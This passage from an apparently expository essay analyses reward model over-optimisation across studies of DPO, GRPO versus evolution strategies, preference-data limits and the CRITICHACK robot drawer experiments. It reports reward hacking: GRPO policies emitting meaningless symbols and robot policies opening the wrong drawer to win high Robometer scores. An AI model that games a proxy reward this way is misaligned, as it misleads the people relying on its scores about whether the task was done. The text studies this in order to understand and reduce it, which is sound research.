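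The better search should have raised gold reward if the runs without a penalty had been stuck on unusually bad exploits, and lowered it if getting stuck had protected them. Neither happened, so the solver effect probably differed little between the two kinds of run. This doesn't show that the effect was zero, because both searches may have fallen well short of the proxy's maximum. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

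They found that a larger policy didn't over-optimise more, either. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. If small policies were getting trapped where large ones were not, I would expect a clearer difference, though two sizes are weak evidence.

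*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) did find a large effect of policy size, but with methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for the tilted policy to turn the Bradley–Terry loss into a loss on the policy itself, then trains on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling new responses. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and two similar methods to train policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. The smallest policy began to get worse almost immediately, and the largest was much less affected.

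The same hump therefore appears even when training can't stall for lack of sampled responses. But DPO doesn't hold the proxy fixed, since the policy also serves as its own reward model, and a larger policy may be a better reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the curve's shape doesn't show which optimiser produced it.

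In one experiment, a better optimiser seems to have done less harm. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly, with a higher reward the closer an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. They compared GRPO with an evolution strategy, which makes 30 randomly altered copies of the network, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. With a KL penalty of zero or 0.01, GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, even without a penalty. It also earned more reward, averaging 0.889 and 0.919 under two settings, against 0.867 and 0.871 for GRPO.

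Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging over copies of the model with altered weights smooths a jagged reward surface. An exploit that works only for very particular weights would earn little on average, because most copies would lose it. That would fit the view that local optima add to the harm, but they note that there is no direct evidence for this explanation yet. They also left the runs that learned the exploit out of GRPO's averages, so we can't tell whether those runs had a lower reward. Because the reward depends only on length, meaningless symbols of the right length earn as much as the right answer. The evolution strategy may therefore have found a more desirable solution among many with the same reward, without escaping from a local optimum with a lower one.

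### Preference data limits every optimiser

A perfect search can't recover information that the comparisons don't contain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much this limits the gain in gold reward. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

The proof is for a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy selects responses independently of gold reward, so its average gold reward is μ. The developer learns about gold reward only from the comparisons.

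The upper limit has two parts. The KL budget supplies one of them. For any positive number t, a standard inequality about relative entropy gives

t × gain ≤ K + log E[exp(t(R − μ))],

where R is now the gold reward of a response drawn from the reference policy. Since R has a normal distribution, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

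The data supply the other part. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the expected gold reward of any other response is still μ. A policy therefore can't gain more than the expected lead of the best response that appears in the comparisons and suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM responses meet both conditions, and the best of them leads the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Together,

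gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Suppose p is 1%. With 600 comparisons and a generous KL budget, the limit is 2.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons it is 4.2σ, so 500 times as much data less than doubles it. Even with the larger dataset, increasing the budget beyond 8.7 nats doesn't raise the limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer searches for the policy, so the limit applies equally to gradient training, best-of-n and a perfect global solver.

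Huang and colleagues prove a related limit in terms of the reward model's error. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, and let C be the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) under the policy π we want to match. For any method of choosing responses, there are cases where it falls short of π by at least ¼√(Cε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall in such cases is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

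Neither limit explains why gold reward falls, and in the model of Aouad and colleagues it need not fall. If the proxy gives every response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, every policy the developer can choose has equal expected gold and proxy reward, so maximising the proxy harder can't hurt on average. Stopping at a local optimum then loses exactly as much expected gold reward as expected proxy reward, so local optima can only add to the harm. Stopping short can protect gold reward only if the reward model's scores are wrong in a way that the available data would, on average, have corrected.

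Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They applied best-of-n to these responses and, separately, reweighted them to approximate the tilted policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any strength of optimisation.

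A straight line in √(log M) fitted these peaks closely, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.99 under both methods. A straight line in M had an R² of only about 0.5. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Stopping the optimiser at these peaks also requires gold scores, which a developer wouldn't have.

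Best-of-n and tilting are nearly the same optimiser, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the choice of optimiser hardly matters. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n becomes equivalent to the solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning in the limit, assuming access to the optimal reward. In this experiment, both methods also chose from the same pool of responses. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policy by gradient and left that to future work. Their results therefore support a limit on what any optimiser can gain, but they can't show how far below that limit gradient training stops, or whether local optima are the reason.

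### The same visual reward under two optimisers

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, did train policies by gradient, and compared two ways of doing so on the same reward model. The policies controlled a robot arm that was supposed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, scored each attempt from eight video frames and the written instruction. Some attempts opened the upper drawer instead, and Robometer often scored these as highly as real successes. The gold reward was based on the simulator's record of which drawer had opened.

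The policy was a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into movements in several steps. In full training, PPO adjusted all 251.7 million weights in the part of the network that does this. In constrained training, Luo and colleagues froze the network and trained a selector to choose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into it. For the drawer task, the selector has 24 adjustable numbers, and each sequence starts with a probability of 1/24, so this optimiser should not easily miss the best one.

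The table pools five runs of each kind. Both kinds used the same underlying network, which had already had some training on learned rewards.

| Training | Robometer score | Success | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0.34 → 0.40 | 23% → 31% | 17% → 20% |
| Selector | 0.35 → 0.78 | 19% → 7% | 18% → 83% |

The selector gained about seven times as much reward and did far more harm. Selectors trained on the simulator's own measure of task completion succeeded 77% of the time, so the small set of options didn't cause the harm. For this reward model, better optimisation made the outcome worse, which contradicts the view that local optima add to the harm.

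Full training did less harm, but there is no sign that a local optimum was the reason. Robometer's score and the rate of wrong-drawer attempts were still rising when training ended after 40 iterations. In another five runs, which started from a policy that had never trained on a learned reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer attempts by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues ran three of these policies on a real robot, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for policies trained on task completion.

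The tilted policy explains how success can first rise and then fall. Before full training, the average Robometer score was 0.63 for successes, 0.70 for wrong-drawer attempts and about 0.13 for other failures. If we simplify by giving every attempt the average score of its type, the exact optimum for each KL penalty β is:

| β | Average score | Success | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.34 | 23% | 17% |
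| 1 | 0.41 | 30% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 45% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 4% | 96% |

At first, both successes and wrong-drawer attempts replace the low-scoring failures. Once few low-scoring failures are left, wrong-drawer attempts replace successes. Every row is a global optimum, so local optima don't cause the rise and fall in successes. Luo and colleagues used the actual scores to make similar predictions for 26 combinations of selector, task and reward. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success.

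The comparison also shows that KL can be misleading across optimisers. Full training moved the policy by 2.15 nats per decision, or about 160 nats over the 75 decisions in an attempt. The selectors did far more harm but moved by an average of 2.07 nats per attempt, about 80 times less.

Full training can also do severe harm when the starting policy makes that harm easy to reach. In another task, the robot had to pick a red cube over one of almost the same colour and stack it on a block. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in one of the two positions. When the wrong cube was in that position, full training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, full training reduced wrong stacks from 18% to 0%. They had predicted both results before training, from the starting policy's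 attempts. The reward model and the optimiser were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choices that the starting policy gave the optimiser, as the third view would suggest.

Changing the reward had just as large an effect. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues moved any objects the instruction didn't name back to their original places, rendered the video again and scored the new frames with Robometer. With the wrong cube in the favoured position, full training on this reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

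The drawer selectors allow a rough estimate of both the mismatch loss and the solver effect. Training on task completion raised success by 58 percentage points. Luo and colleagues calculate that the exact optimum for Robometer, at the KL that the Robometer selectors reached, would have lowered success by 9.1 points. The selectors actually trained on Robometer lowered it by 12.5. The mismatch loss is therefore about 67 points, and the solver effect is about 3 points of additional harm. Each run had only 32 or 64 test attempts, so the 3 points could easily be chance. The mismatch loss is also approximate, because the selectors trained on task completion may have moved by a different amount of KL, but almost all the harm came from the reward model.

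There is no equally direct estimate for full training, because Luo and colleagues matched the tilted policy to the trained one by reward gain, not by KL. For the policy that had already trained on learned rewards, the predicted gains were 4.1 points in success and 3.9 points in wrong-drawer attempts, and the actual gains were 8.4 and 3.8. For the policy that had not, the predicted gains were 9.7 and 7.2, and the actual gains averaged 10.0 and 10.2 over eight training runs. Gradient training did better than the exact tilt in the first case and mostly worse in the second, with no consistent sign that it was getting stuck in local optima that were either safer or more harmful.
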